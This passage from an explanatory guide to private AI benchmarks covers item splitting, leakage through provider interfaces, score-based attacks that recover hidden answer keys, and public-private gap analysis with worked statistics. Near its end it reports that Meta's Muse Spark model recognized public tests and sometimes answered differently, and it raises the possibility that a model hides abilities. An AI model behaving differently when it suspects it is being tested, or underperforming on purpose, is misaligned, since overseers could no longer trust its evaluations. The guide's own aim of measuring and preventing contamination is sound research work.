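4. Work out how many private items the evaluation needs.
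5. Within each combination of topic and difficulty, assign items at random to the private and public parts.
6. Publish only the public part. The owner can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, to prove later that the items are still the same.

The formulas in the earlier sections show how large the private part needs to be. Measuring a score near 50% to within 4 points either way takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.04², or about 600 items, and a score near 80% takes about 384. Comparing two models can take more. The earlier example of a 3-point difference needed 1,200 items.

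Suppose the owner needs 600 private items and has 900 that passed the checks, evenly spread over four topics and three levels of difficulty. Each of the 12 combinations then has 75 items, of which 50 go to the private part and 25 to the public part. The difficulty ratings should come from people or from a model running on the owner's computers, because trying the items on a company's online model would expose them to that company.

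Variants of the same item should be kept together in either the public or the private set, because otherwise the public variants will reveal the private ones. This may not be enough if every item is built the same way, as Spiesberger and colleagues' results on MuSR showed.

Random assignment works because every item in a group has the same chance of ending up private, including unusually tricky items and items with errors that the checkers missed. Any remaining difference in difficulty between the two parts is due to chance, and the evaluator can calculate how large it is likely to be.

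*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examines a machine-learning competition run by the company Kaggle. It had 12,000 test cases, 3,600 for live scores and 8,400 for the final ranking. The top 50 entries tended to do slightly worse on the 3,600, the opposite of what one would expect if the live scores had leaked information. Blum and Hardt then split the 8,400 cases in half at random 20 times and found that chance could easily produce differences of that size. The 50 entries' scores tended to rise and fall together because the entries used similar methods and failed on roughly the same cases.

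Items written later have no such guarantee. The writers may be different people, or may have seen which public items the models can solve and aimed for something harder. If a model then does worse on the new items, the owner needs further tests, described in the next section, to tell whether the old items leaked or the new ones are harder.

The public and private parts of a test can differ, as they do in the ARC benchmarks, which are sets of visual puzzles that most people find easy. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that the private puzzles in the original version were harder than the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers of the newest version deliberately left some of the private games' mechanics out of the public set to make it harder to tune a system for them. This suits a test of how well systems cope with novelty, but it means that a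 lower private score is not evidence of a leak.

### Who holds the items

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions public, answers hidden | Anyone can take the test without handing over a model | Developers can work out the answers and train on them |
| A neutral body holds everything | No developer controls the test | It depends on the body's money, speed and reputation |
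| The model goes to the data | Questions never leave the evaluator's computers | Many developers won't hand over their models |
| Fresh items at intervals | Leaks do limited damage | New items cost money and may differ in difficulty |

Kaggle competitions traditionally release the test questions and keep the answers private. This is weak protection for language model tests, because a developer can pay experts or use a stronger model to answer the questions. It still makes sense when nobody can know the answers yet, as with forecasts.

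NIST has used the second for many years to test face-recognition software. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes how NIST publishes detailed reports on each product's errors but keeps the test images secret, often even after a test is over. Any vendor may take part, and NIST has no commercial stake in who does well.

To bring a model to the data, the developer usually packs it into a container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on any suitable computer. The evaluator then runs it without an internet connection. NIST's *SRSE Participation Agreement* requires this for a secret speaker-recognition test.

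The ARC Prize, a competition based on the ARC puzzles, did something similar with its private set. Systems had two hours on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, which ruled out the largest models. The organisers therefore tested commercial models on a separate set of 100 "semi-private" puzzles to avoid the risk of leaking the private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed 120 semi-private puzzles, with a warning that they had gone through commercial interfaces and might have leaked, and 120 fully private ones for the final scoring. Any test owner who has to evaluate both commercial models and systems that fit within such hardware limits could copy this design.

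Owners who plan to replace their items regularly can write several years' worth at once and randomly assign them to batches. A pool of 2,400 items gives four batches of 600 that differ only by chance, but the last batch may be too easy for current models by the time the owner uses it.

Some tests don't need to be secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built *FrontierMath Erdős* from 68 mathematical conjectures that had no known proof as of August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorized a proof. Once someone proves a conjecture, Epoch can drop it from comparisons involving models trained after the proof appeared. The list will therefore shrink, and few subjects have a supply of unsolved problems whose solutions are easy to check.

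### Testing a model on its developer's servers

Most leading commercial models run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. To test one, the evaluator has to send each question in full through the provider's interface (API), and the provider can keep an exact copy of them all. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school exams, where a pupil remembers a few questions at most.

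A contract with the model's provider can reduce the risk of test questions leaking. It should prohibit training on the questions, set a date for deleting them, and restrict which employees can read them. It should also cover any cloud company that hosts the model and any system that stores suspicious prompts for review, since such systems are likely to flag questions about weapons. Some providers let business customers turn off prompt storage. An evaluator can rarely check that a provider keeps these promises, so it is worth asking for the right to inspect its logs.

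Technical measures depend less on trust:

- Grade the answers on the evaluator's own computers, so that the answer key never goes to the provider.
- Leave the benchmark's name and item numbers out of the prompts, so that nobody can easily find the questions in the logs.
- Where the developer agrees, run its model on isolated machines that the evaluator controls, or on processors that keep data encrypted while working on it.
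- Keep a reserve of items that never go through any provider's interface.
- Record which company received which items, and when.

The first model that a company submits can't have trained on the questions sent to test it, but its successors might have, so their scores are harder to trust. According to Truong and colleagues, Scale AI's private SEAL leaderboards exclude models that may have seen the questions through earlier tests.

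### How scores give away the answers

A private test can leak even if nobody outside sees the answers, because every score contains a little information about them.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and the owner reports exact scores. A competitor submits a list of guesses, then changes the answer to question 1 and resubmits. The score rises by 0.2 points if the new answer is right and falls by 0.2 points if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the competitor can recover the whole answer key in 501 submissions.

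Rounding scores to whole points makes this method much harder, but Blum and Hardt describe another that still works with rounded scores. The competitor submits many lists of random guesses and keeps those that score above 50%. The final answer to each question is the majority vote of the remaining lists, which combines their small advantages over chance. With 500 questions and 500 random lists, the final list would score about 71%. The competitor has learned nothing about the subject and would still get only 50% on any other questions.

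Hiding the questions too stops a developer from submitting lists of answers, but the developer can still submit many versions of a model and build on the ones that do well. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 systems each had a true score of 50% and independent luck, the best would score about 69% by chance. The real entries varied in quality and shared much of their luck, so this isn't an estimate of the actual bias, but the organisers acknowledged the risk.

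Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tried a version of the voting attack on results from four sets of language-model tests. Their attacker submitted thousands of routers, programs that pass each question to one of two models according to a random rule, and then combined them by majority vote. They compared two kinds of feedback:

| What the attacker saw | Score gap between reused and unused questions | Falsely ranked first |
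|---|---|---|
| Overall score, only when it set a new record | 4.1 points | 49% of runs |
| Scores for each task, from any router that no earlier one had beaten across the board | 8.4 points | 95% of runs |

The gaps are 90th percentiles, averaged over the four sets, so about a tenth of runs had larger gaps. The attacker needed 2,048 submissions for one set and 32,768 for each of the others, far more than a normal developer would make. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. They cite reassuring evidence from older benchmarks, including a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. But those benchmarks mostly had one overall score, and Allouah and Duchi's result suggests that leaderboards with many separate scores are more vulnerable.

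### Revealing less with each score

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that a test set can stay reliable through many uses if each use reveals very little about its contents. In one argument, they count the possible answers.

If a model is chosen before any scoring on a private set of 5,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that its score is more than 5 points from its true value below 3 in 100 billion. Suppose instead that the developer has already received 20 yes-or-no answers from the test owner, such as whether a model scored above 70%. The developer's next model may depend on those answers, but there are only 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers. Even if each set led to a different model, the chance of an error of more than 5 points would stay below 1 in 30,000. Twenty exact scores could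 contain more than 240 bits of information instead of 20, and the same calculation would then provide no guarantee.

Their main method, Thresholdout, lets an analyst who has training data check results on a holdout set, which is data kept aside for testing. The program compares a model's average result on the two sets. If the averages are close, the analyst learns only that. If they aren't, the check fails and the analyst gets a figure with random noise added. The analyst can run an enormous number of checks as long as they don't fail too often, so the owner of the holdout set has to limit the number of failures and stop the checks when that limit is reached.

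Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies a similar idea to leaderboards:

1. Score the new submission privately.
2. If it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

With a margin of 2 points, a competitor's published score can rise at most about 50 times, however many entries they submit. The worst-case error grows roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas with exact scores it can grow with the square root of that number. In another version, the margin is one paired standard error, so nobody has to choose it in advance. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 Kaggle submissions with this version and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle.

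The Ladder fails if one competitor uses many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also hides the scores of models that didn't set a record, which is fine in a contest but not in a safety test, where a regulator needs to know how each model did.

For most owners of private tests, the following rules are a reasonable compromise:

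- Limit the number of submissions per organisation rather than per account. One score for each model that the organisation releases is a good default.
- Publish every score, with no option to withdraw it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended this for Chatbot Arena, along with a public limit on private variants, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes.
- Round scores to about one standard error, which for 500 items means to the nearest 2 points. This slows leaks but doesn't stop them.
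- Give developers one overall score or a few broad ones, never results for single items. The owner can keep the item-level results and publish the paired comparisons between models.
- Keep part of the private set for occasional checks, and give developers no feedback from it. If scores on the rest rise faster than scores on the reserve, replace the items in regular use.

Rounding scores and hiding item-level results make a report less informative. An owner who tests ten models a year can safely report more detail than one who accepts a submission every day.

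Owners should also decide in advance when to retire items. Good reasons include finding an item online, learning that a provider stored it, reaching a set number of reported scores, and finding that nearly every model now gets it right. The owner can then publish the retired items with their answers so outsiders can check the test behind the old scores.

### The case against secrecy

Until that happens, outsiders have to trust the owner, because they can't look for wrong answers, repeat the scoring, or judge whether a test of "reasoning" actually tests obscure facts. Owners may also have reasons to favour some companies. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. A client whose training data resembled the test could gain an advantage without seeing any of the questions. The same concern applies to DualChem, Scale's secret chemistry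 test.

Some critics would therefore publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding new tests. Stanford University comes close to this with HELM, a collection of tests for which it publishes nearly all the prompts and the models' answers. Other critics would keep everything secret because they think models can memorize anything they are trained on.

Truong and colleagues argue that a test's owner should hide the questions and answers but publish what the test is meant to measure, how it was built, and the evidence that it works. They use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, as an example to follow. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

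This is sensible, but the paper is unclear about scoring rules. It counts the rules for marking answers and combining them into a score as private content, yet it also says that owners should make scoring criteria transparent. Owners should publish these rules, because a percentage means little to a reader who doesn't know how the evaluator calculated it. The paper also relies on descriptions of five existing tests, none of which fully follows its advice, so it doesn't show that the combination works better in practice.

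### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems. Dozens of mathematicians contributed, many without knowing that OpenAI was paying for it. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role without OpenAI's permission, and Epoch made the partnership public only in December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model.

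Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later stated that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. An Epoch employee said separately that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

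Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it had an advantage over its rivals. A company that has the questions and answers can score every experimental version of a model as often as it likes, so limiting submissions can't protect the test.

The holdout only partly solves this problem. OpenAI was to receive the 50 problem statements without the solutions, so its mathematicians or models could try to solve them. A score on 50 problems is also imprecise. If a model solved 25 of them, the 95% interval would run from 37% to 63%, so the holdout could reveal only a large advantage. Epoch was still finalizing the 50 when it published the terms, and didn't say whether it would choose them at random. In 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that results for the holdout didn't seem to be public.

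Epoch AI has other customers among the companies whose models it tests. Google, for example, commissioned Epoch's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, though Epoch disclosed this and kept editorial control.

Many of the problems also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the problems, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Of the remaining 338, 12 are public.

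Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Models' rankings stayed similar on the new version, but their scores all rose, so the old scores had understated how good AI was at mathematics. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. With only 41 private problems in the hardest group, the interval for that 88% is about 74% to 95%. Better models have little room left to show an improvement, so Epoch may soon have to retire the set.

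Publishing every problem might not have exposed the errors sooner. SWE-bench Verified was public, and 18 months passed before OpenAI reported how many of its tests were faulty. But publishing a random sample would have helped. If 42% of all the problems had errors and 12 chosen at random had been public, the chance that all 12 were free of errors would have been about 1 in 700. Mathematicians who checked those 12 carefully would almost certainly have found an error, and could have warned that the secret problems probably had errors too. This only works if the owner doesn't pick the best problems to publish.

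FrontierMath suggests that Truong and colleagues' formula needs two additions, neither of which would reveal any questions. Owners of private tests should publish a list of who owns the items, who paid for them and who has seen which ones. They should also have independent experts check a random sample of the private items and publish the error rate.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of blind tests that NIST launched in July 2026, comes closer to keeping test content private while making the test design public. Outside organisations can contribute a dataset and a task, or submit a model for testing. NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

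In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to expand in four phases to hundreds of tasks and datasets, but gives no dates for the phases. It promises to publish measures of uncertainty with every score. According to the *AITE Overview*, NIST will publish the results of all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them. That should prevent companies from quietly withdrawing bad results.

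The first three tests all involve images, and lower scores are better on each. In August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one system, an unnamed openly available model from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1".

| Task | Test cases | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the state of a quantum dot, a tiny structure that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
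| Decide whether software has correctly identified genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genetics score is worse than guessing. It averages the rates of the two kinds of mistake, so tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The quantum-dot score is probably also poor. The model must give a probability for each of three states, and if NIST averages the squared errors over all three, always answering one third for each would score 0.22 or better.

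These results show that the system works, but not yet how leading models compare. NIST warns that scores on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. Participation is voluntary, so the programme's value will depend on whether the main developers submit their best models. The road map has no limit on repeated submissions, and NIST will probably need one once developers start using the scores to improve their models.

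## Measuring the gap between public and private scores

The public-private gap is a model's score on an evaluation's public items minus its score on comparable private items. Training on the public items should make the gap positive, but luck or harder private items can also make it positive. The evaluator has to account for both before attributing a positive gap to training.

### The gap and its standard error

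The evaluator can't pair answers here, because one model answers two different sets of questions. The uncertainties of the two scores therefore add up:

gap SE = √( SE_public² + SE_private² )

If a model scores 82% on 500 public items and 74% on 200 private ones, the standard errors are 1.7 and 3.1 points. The gap is 8 points, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 15 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

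If the owner split a single pool of items at random, the evaluator needs to do little more than compare the public and private scores. But if someone wrote the private items later or took them from another source, the private score may be lower simply because those items are harder.

The size of a gap also gives a rough idea of how much leaked. Suppose the model has memorized a share *f* of the public items, gets all of those right, and does as well on the rest as on the private items. Then

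gap = f × (100% − private score)

In the example, a gap of 8 points would mean that the model had memorized about 31% of the public items. The gap also becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that scores 95% on the private items can't have a gap of more than 5 points, even if it has memorized every public item.

### Correcting for difficulty with a reference model

To estimate how much harder the private items are, the evaluator can measure the gap of a reference model, one trained before the public items existed. Suppose it scores 70% on the public items and 66% on the private ones. Its gap is 4 points, so half of the tested model's 8 points may have nothing to do with exposure. The other half is the excess gap:

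excess gap = tested model's gap − reference model's gap = 8 − 4 = 4 points

Pairing becomes possible again here, because both models answered the same public items and the same private items. The tested model leads the reference model by 12 points on the public set and by 8 on the private set, and the excess gap is the difference between those leads. Each lead has a paired standard error, which depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If that happens on 24% of the items in each set, then

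public lead SE = √( (0.24 − 0.12²) / 500 ) = 2.1 points

private lead SE = √( (0.24 − 0.08²) / 200 ) = 3.4 points

excess gap SE = √( 2.1² + 3.4² ) = 4.0 points

The 95% interval for the excess gap is −3.9 to 11.9 points. Without pairing, it would be −6.4 to 14.4. The evaluator has not shown that the tested model gained anything from the public items, but can't rule out a gain of more than 10 points.

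The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The reference model really hasn't seen the items. An old release date isn't enough if the developer has updated the model since. If the items come from older material, such as code on the web, the model must also predate that material.
- Harder items cost both models the same number of points. If they instead change the odds of success by the same factor, the reference model's 4-point drop corresponds to a drop of 2.9 points for the stronger model. The excess gap is then 5.1 points, which chance could still explain.
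- The items within each set are independent. If they come in groups, both paired standard errors need the clustered formula.
- The evaluator used the same prompt, settings and grader for both sets.

Adding more private items helps less than one might expect. The table changes only the number of items and keeps the example's leads and disagreement rates. The last column gives the excess gap the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting.

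| Public items | Private items | 95% margin on the excess gap (points) | Smallest reliably detectable excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 500 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 500 | No limit | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 2,250 | 2,250 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The 500 public items alone leave a margin of error of 4.2 points, so adding private items can't settle whether a 4-point excess is real. That would take about 2,250 items in each set. An owner who can't write that many can run each item several times or average the gaps of several reference models. Both methods remove some noise, but not the noise that comes from having few items.

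### Checking a set that someone wrote later

Many benchmarks have no private part because their authors published everything. An evaluator can still write a new set years afterwards, but then has to show that it matches the old one. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, call such a set a retro-holdout. They accept it only if four tests all fail to find a difference at the 5% level:

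1. Models that predate the benchmark score about the same on both sets.
2. A small language model trained to tell old items from new ones does no better than guessing on items held back from its training.
3. People who see two old items and one new one can't pick out the new one more often than chance would allow.
4. The items in the new set are about as similar in meaning to one another as the items in the old set are.

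The writers start each new item from a randomly chosen old one and match its topic, sentence structure and number of answer options. They avoid facts that emerged after the original benchmark came out. If the original contains mistakes, the new set should contain similar ones.

Haimes and colleagues applied the method to part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They had to leave out the questions that were chosen because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong, since that version is no longer available and nobody can repeat the selection. The same problem would affect any benchmark with items filtered against a particular model.

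The new set passed the tests of whether it matched the public one. Three old models' scores on the two sets differed by between 1.2 and 3.3 points, and a classifier trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In 230 attempts, 23 people picked the new item out of three 31.3% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. The researchers then tested 20 models, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

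A gap of 16 points is hard to explain by a difference in difficulty, but such a difference might explain the smaller gaps. For two of the three old models, the difference between the sets had an error margin of 7 or 8 points, almost as large as Mistral's gap. The comparison of meanings only just passed, with a p-value of 6.7%. As the method requires, the researchers revised the set until it passed, which makes the pass weaker evidence than one on a first attempt. An equivalence test on the old models' scores, with a margin chosen in advance, would be stricter.

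Old models also have a weakness as references because they can score about the same on two tests even when the harder questions differ in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a primary-school pupil who takes two mathematics exams, one covering all the school years and the other jumping from the middle years to university level. The pupil would get about the same score on both, because only the easy questions affect the score at that level. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave the old models extra help, such as example questions and more than one guess.

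### GSM1k

The best-known study of this kind is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to match GSM8K. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. They produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the answer, and the researchers dropped a third of the problems because the two answers differed. They also discarded some of the rest so that the remaining answers were similar in size to GSM8K's.

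People who were shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, though models that old solve few problems of this kind.

The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points, though an earlier version of the paper had reported drops of up to 13. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. With about 1,300 old problems and 1,205 new ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points for a model scoring around 75%, so chance could explain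 a drop of 2 or 3 points but can't plausibly explain a drop of 8.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that seeing the problems beforehand no longer mattered. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. The limited size of the possible gap also fits this explanation, since the top models already scored over 95% on GSM8K and memorization could have added only a few points.

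A drop also didn't always mean that a model had seen the test. The rank correlation between the probability a model gave GSM8K's text and the size of its drop was only 0.36, and it should have been higher if memorization were the whole cause. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training leaked information about how to solve the problems without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models had hardly any drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers can also create a gap without any leak by collecting training problems similar to the benchmark's or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

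Haimes and colleagues later tested the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. Their classifier distinguished these from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance, and their comparison of meanings also found a difference. So GSM1k would have failed as a retro-holdout, at least on that sample. But problems can differ in style without differing in difficulty, and the timed test with people found no sign that the new problems were harder.

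### Public and commercial code

SWE-bench Pro has a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects and a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from start-ups. In its 2025 paper, Scale Labs published two sets of public scores, one of them from runs limited to $2 per task. (A dash means that the paper gives no score.)

| Model | Public | Public, $2 limit | Commercial |
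|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | – | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | – | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 4.9% | 3.6% |

GPT-5's gap is 10 points with the public scores from runs with a spending limit and 26 points with the other public scores. The choice of public scores therefore changes the gap by 16 points, which is more than the smaller gap itself. Scale Labs doesn't state whether the commercial runs had a spending limit. However, all six entries in the commercial table also appear in the table of limited runs, while only two appear in the other public table, so the smaller gap is probably the fairer one.

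Even the smaller gap is weak evidence of contamination. If the tasks were independent, the gap's confidence interval would run from about 5 to 15 points for GPT-5, and Opus 4.1's gap of 4.9 points could be due to chance. But the tasks come from a small number of projects, and success rates on the public ones ranged from below 10% to above 50%, so the true intervals must be wider. The models in the table also came out before the benchmark, so they can't have trained on its own task descriptions, though they may have learned the open-source projects' code. Scale Labs attributes the gap to the difficulty of business software.

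Scale Labs also holds back 858 tasks from 12 further open-source projects, chosen by the same rules as the public ones, to check for overfitting later. The paper gives no scores for them. Now that the best public score has risen above 80%, scores on these tasks would be more useful than another comparison with the start-ups' code.

Newer tasks have the same problem as commercial ones. According to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a system that solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified solved about 19% of a set of more recent tasks. The paper suggests overfitting as a possible reason. The Verified tasks may also have been easier, because engineers had screened them for clarity. The comparison had no reference model to separate the two effects.

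### Recent benchmarks with no visible gap

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) splits 820 new problems into 615 public and 205 private ones. The problems require ordinary knowledge but careful thought. In one, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

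The researchers tested 22 models in 47 configurations, which differed mostly in the amount of reasoning. They estimated each configuration's ability separately from the public and the private problems. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did systematically better on the public problems.

This result was expected. All 820 problems were private until after the tests, so no model could have trained on them. It shows that the split is fair, but not whether any model trains on public benchmarks. The scores will be more useful later, when these 47 configurations can serve as reference models for systems trained after the public problems came out. They are also far stronger than the old models that had to be used for GSM1k and the retro-holdout.

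Patel and colleagues plan to review any future model whose two ability estimates differ by more than two standard errors. That threshold looks too strict. The published 95% intervals for the whole benchmark are mostly about ±0.05 on the ability scale, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.12 for the difference between the two parts. The tested configurations were all clean, yet their median difference was 0.13, so about half of them would need a review. The threshold is probably this low because the standard error formula counts five graders' marks for the same answer as five separate results. A cut-off based on the spread of differences among the clean configurations would be safer. Only about one in 20 of them had a difference above 0.45.

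In *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) collected 21,805 multiple-choice questions from Greek school, university and professional exams. They kept about 23% of each subject's questions private. Models' average scores on the public and private questions had a correlation above 0.998.

Such a high correlation means that the private part ranks models in almost the same order. It would be just as high if every model scored ten points lower on the private part. The average gap between public and private scores would show such a drop. With 16,857 public and 4,948 private questions, the gap's margin of error for a model scoring 80% would be only about 1.3 points, so the gap should be published for a benchmark of this size.

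Even a gap of zero would be weak evidence against contamination here, because both parts come from exams that were already publicly available. The researchers think most of the material was outside normal web collections, in PDF and Word files, but they acknowledge that some models may have trained on it.

Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, withhold whole exam years from two other Greek benchmarks and report that models rank much the same on the private questions as on the public ones. They tested only four models. One of the private sets has 64 questions from the 2019 entrance exams for selective state schools, but the Greek government publishes those exams online, so a model could have trained on them as easily as on the public questions. The other set, 222 questions from the 2026 university entrance exams, is a better test for any model trained before those exams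 took place.

### Other causes of a gap

Faulty items can create a gap if one set has more of them. Suppose a model can answer 80% of sound questions and always fails the faulty ones. If 2% of the public items and 7% of the private ones are faulty, it scores 78.4% on the public set and 74.4% on the private set, a gap of 4 points. Newly written sets are more likely to have faulty items because fewer people have checked them. Comparing the model with a reference model removes most of this effect, since the faulty items lower the reference model's score too.

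Developers may also have tuned a model to a benchmark's format. A model trained on thousands of four-option questions may lose points if the private set asks for written answers, even if both sets test the same knowledge. To test for this, an evaluator can rewrite some private items in the public format and see whether the gap shrinks.

A model may also recognize a public test as a test and behave differently. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, describes this in the company's Muse Spark model. The model's written reasoning often included remarks that it was probably being tested when it worked on public benchmarks, but almost never when it worked on Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities. Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks* puts the rates in Meta's report at 19.8% and 2.0% of samples, respectively. Apollo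 Research, an outside evaluator, had found a higher rate of such remarks in Muse Spark than in any other model it had seen.

Kili Technology, which sells custom evaluations, attributes most of that difference to the internal data being unpublished. This may be right, but the tests probably differed in other ways too. Meta also found a noticeable rate of such remarks on some tests of the model's values and honesty. A staged moral dilemma may look like a test even if it is unpublished, while a chemistry question may not. Multiple-choice options and formal wording can also reveal that a question is part of a test. The count includes only written remarks, so it may miss cases in which the model recognized a test without saying so.

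Recognizing a test affects a model's score only if it changes the model's answers. Meta found evidence of this in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly external ones with public materials. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or affected the decision to release the model. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer on the public set, while one that hides an ability would look less capable. A gap between public and private safety scores may therefore not come from memorized answers.

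### Why a zero gap doesn't prove a model is clean

The simplest reason a comparison can fail to reveal inflated public scores is a lack of data. With 500 public and 200 private items, an evaluator will often miss a real inflation of 8 points. An easier private set can also hide a leak. If GSM1k was slightly easier than GSM8K, the drops in models' scores from GSM8K to GSM1k understate the true inflation.

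The gap also doesn't reflect anything that raises both scores, as training on half of MuSR did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment. An evaluator who had kept the other half private would have measured a gap of one point and missed more than 20 points of inflation. Random splitting makes a gap easy to interpret, but it worsens this problem by making the two parts as alike as possible.

The same thing happens if both parts come from one public source, as in GreekMMLU, or if a company has trained on logs of the private questions. To check for this, the evaluator needs a third test of the same ability, built by other people from other material. The third test will differ in difficulty, so the evaluator again needs reference models that have seen none of the three.

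Models that predate the release of a test's public part are hard to find years later, because companies withdraw old models and those still available may be too weak. The test's owner can avoid this problem by scoring several current models on both the public and private parts just before releasing the public part, and keeping the item-level results. Later evaluators can then compare a new model with the old ones item by item, even if the old models are no longer available, provided they use the same prompts, settings and grader as the owner.

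## Recording exactly what was tested

To check a score or compare a new model with it, an evaluator has to repeat the original setup, but published reports often leave out necessary details such as the prompt and temperature. In October 2024, Anthropic claimed that its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch thought different settings were responsible but couldn't determine which ones without those details.

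A ten-point mismatch is unusual on a simple multiple-choice test. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs, most agreed closely. Agent evaluations have many more settings, and changing one can move a score by more than ten points.

### The model

The record should give the full version identifier, such as `o4-mini-2025-04-16`, not just "o4-mini". Providers often point a short name at the newest version, so the same name can refer to a different model a month later. The record should also include the test dates, because a company can change how it runs a model without changing the identifier.

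A developer testing its own model should state whether it tested the version that customers get or an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during development). It should also describe any further training, especially on material related to the test. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that an early version of its o3 model had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Readers need to know this before comparing its score with that of a model that hadn't trained on the dataset.

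Safeguards need their own entry because a company may run filters outside the model, so one tester can get an answer and another a refusal while using the same model identifier. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, why they chose that setting, and how they tried to get round them. The number of refusals is also worth recording.

### Provider, interface and precision
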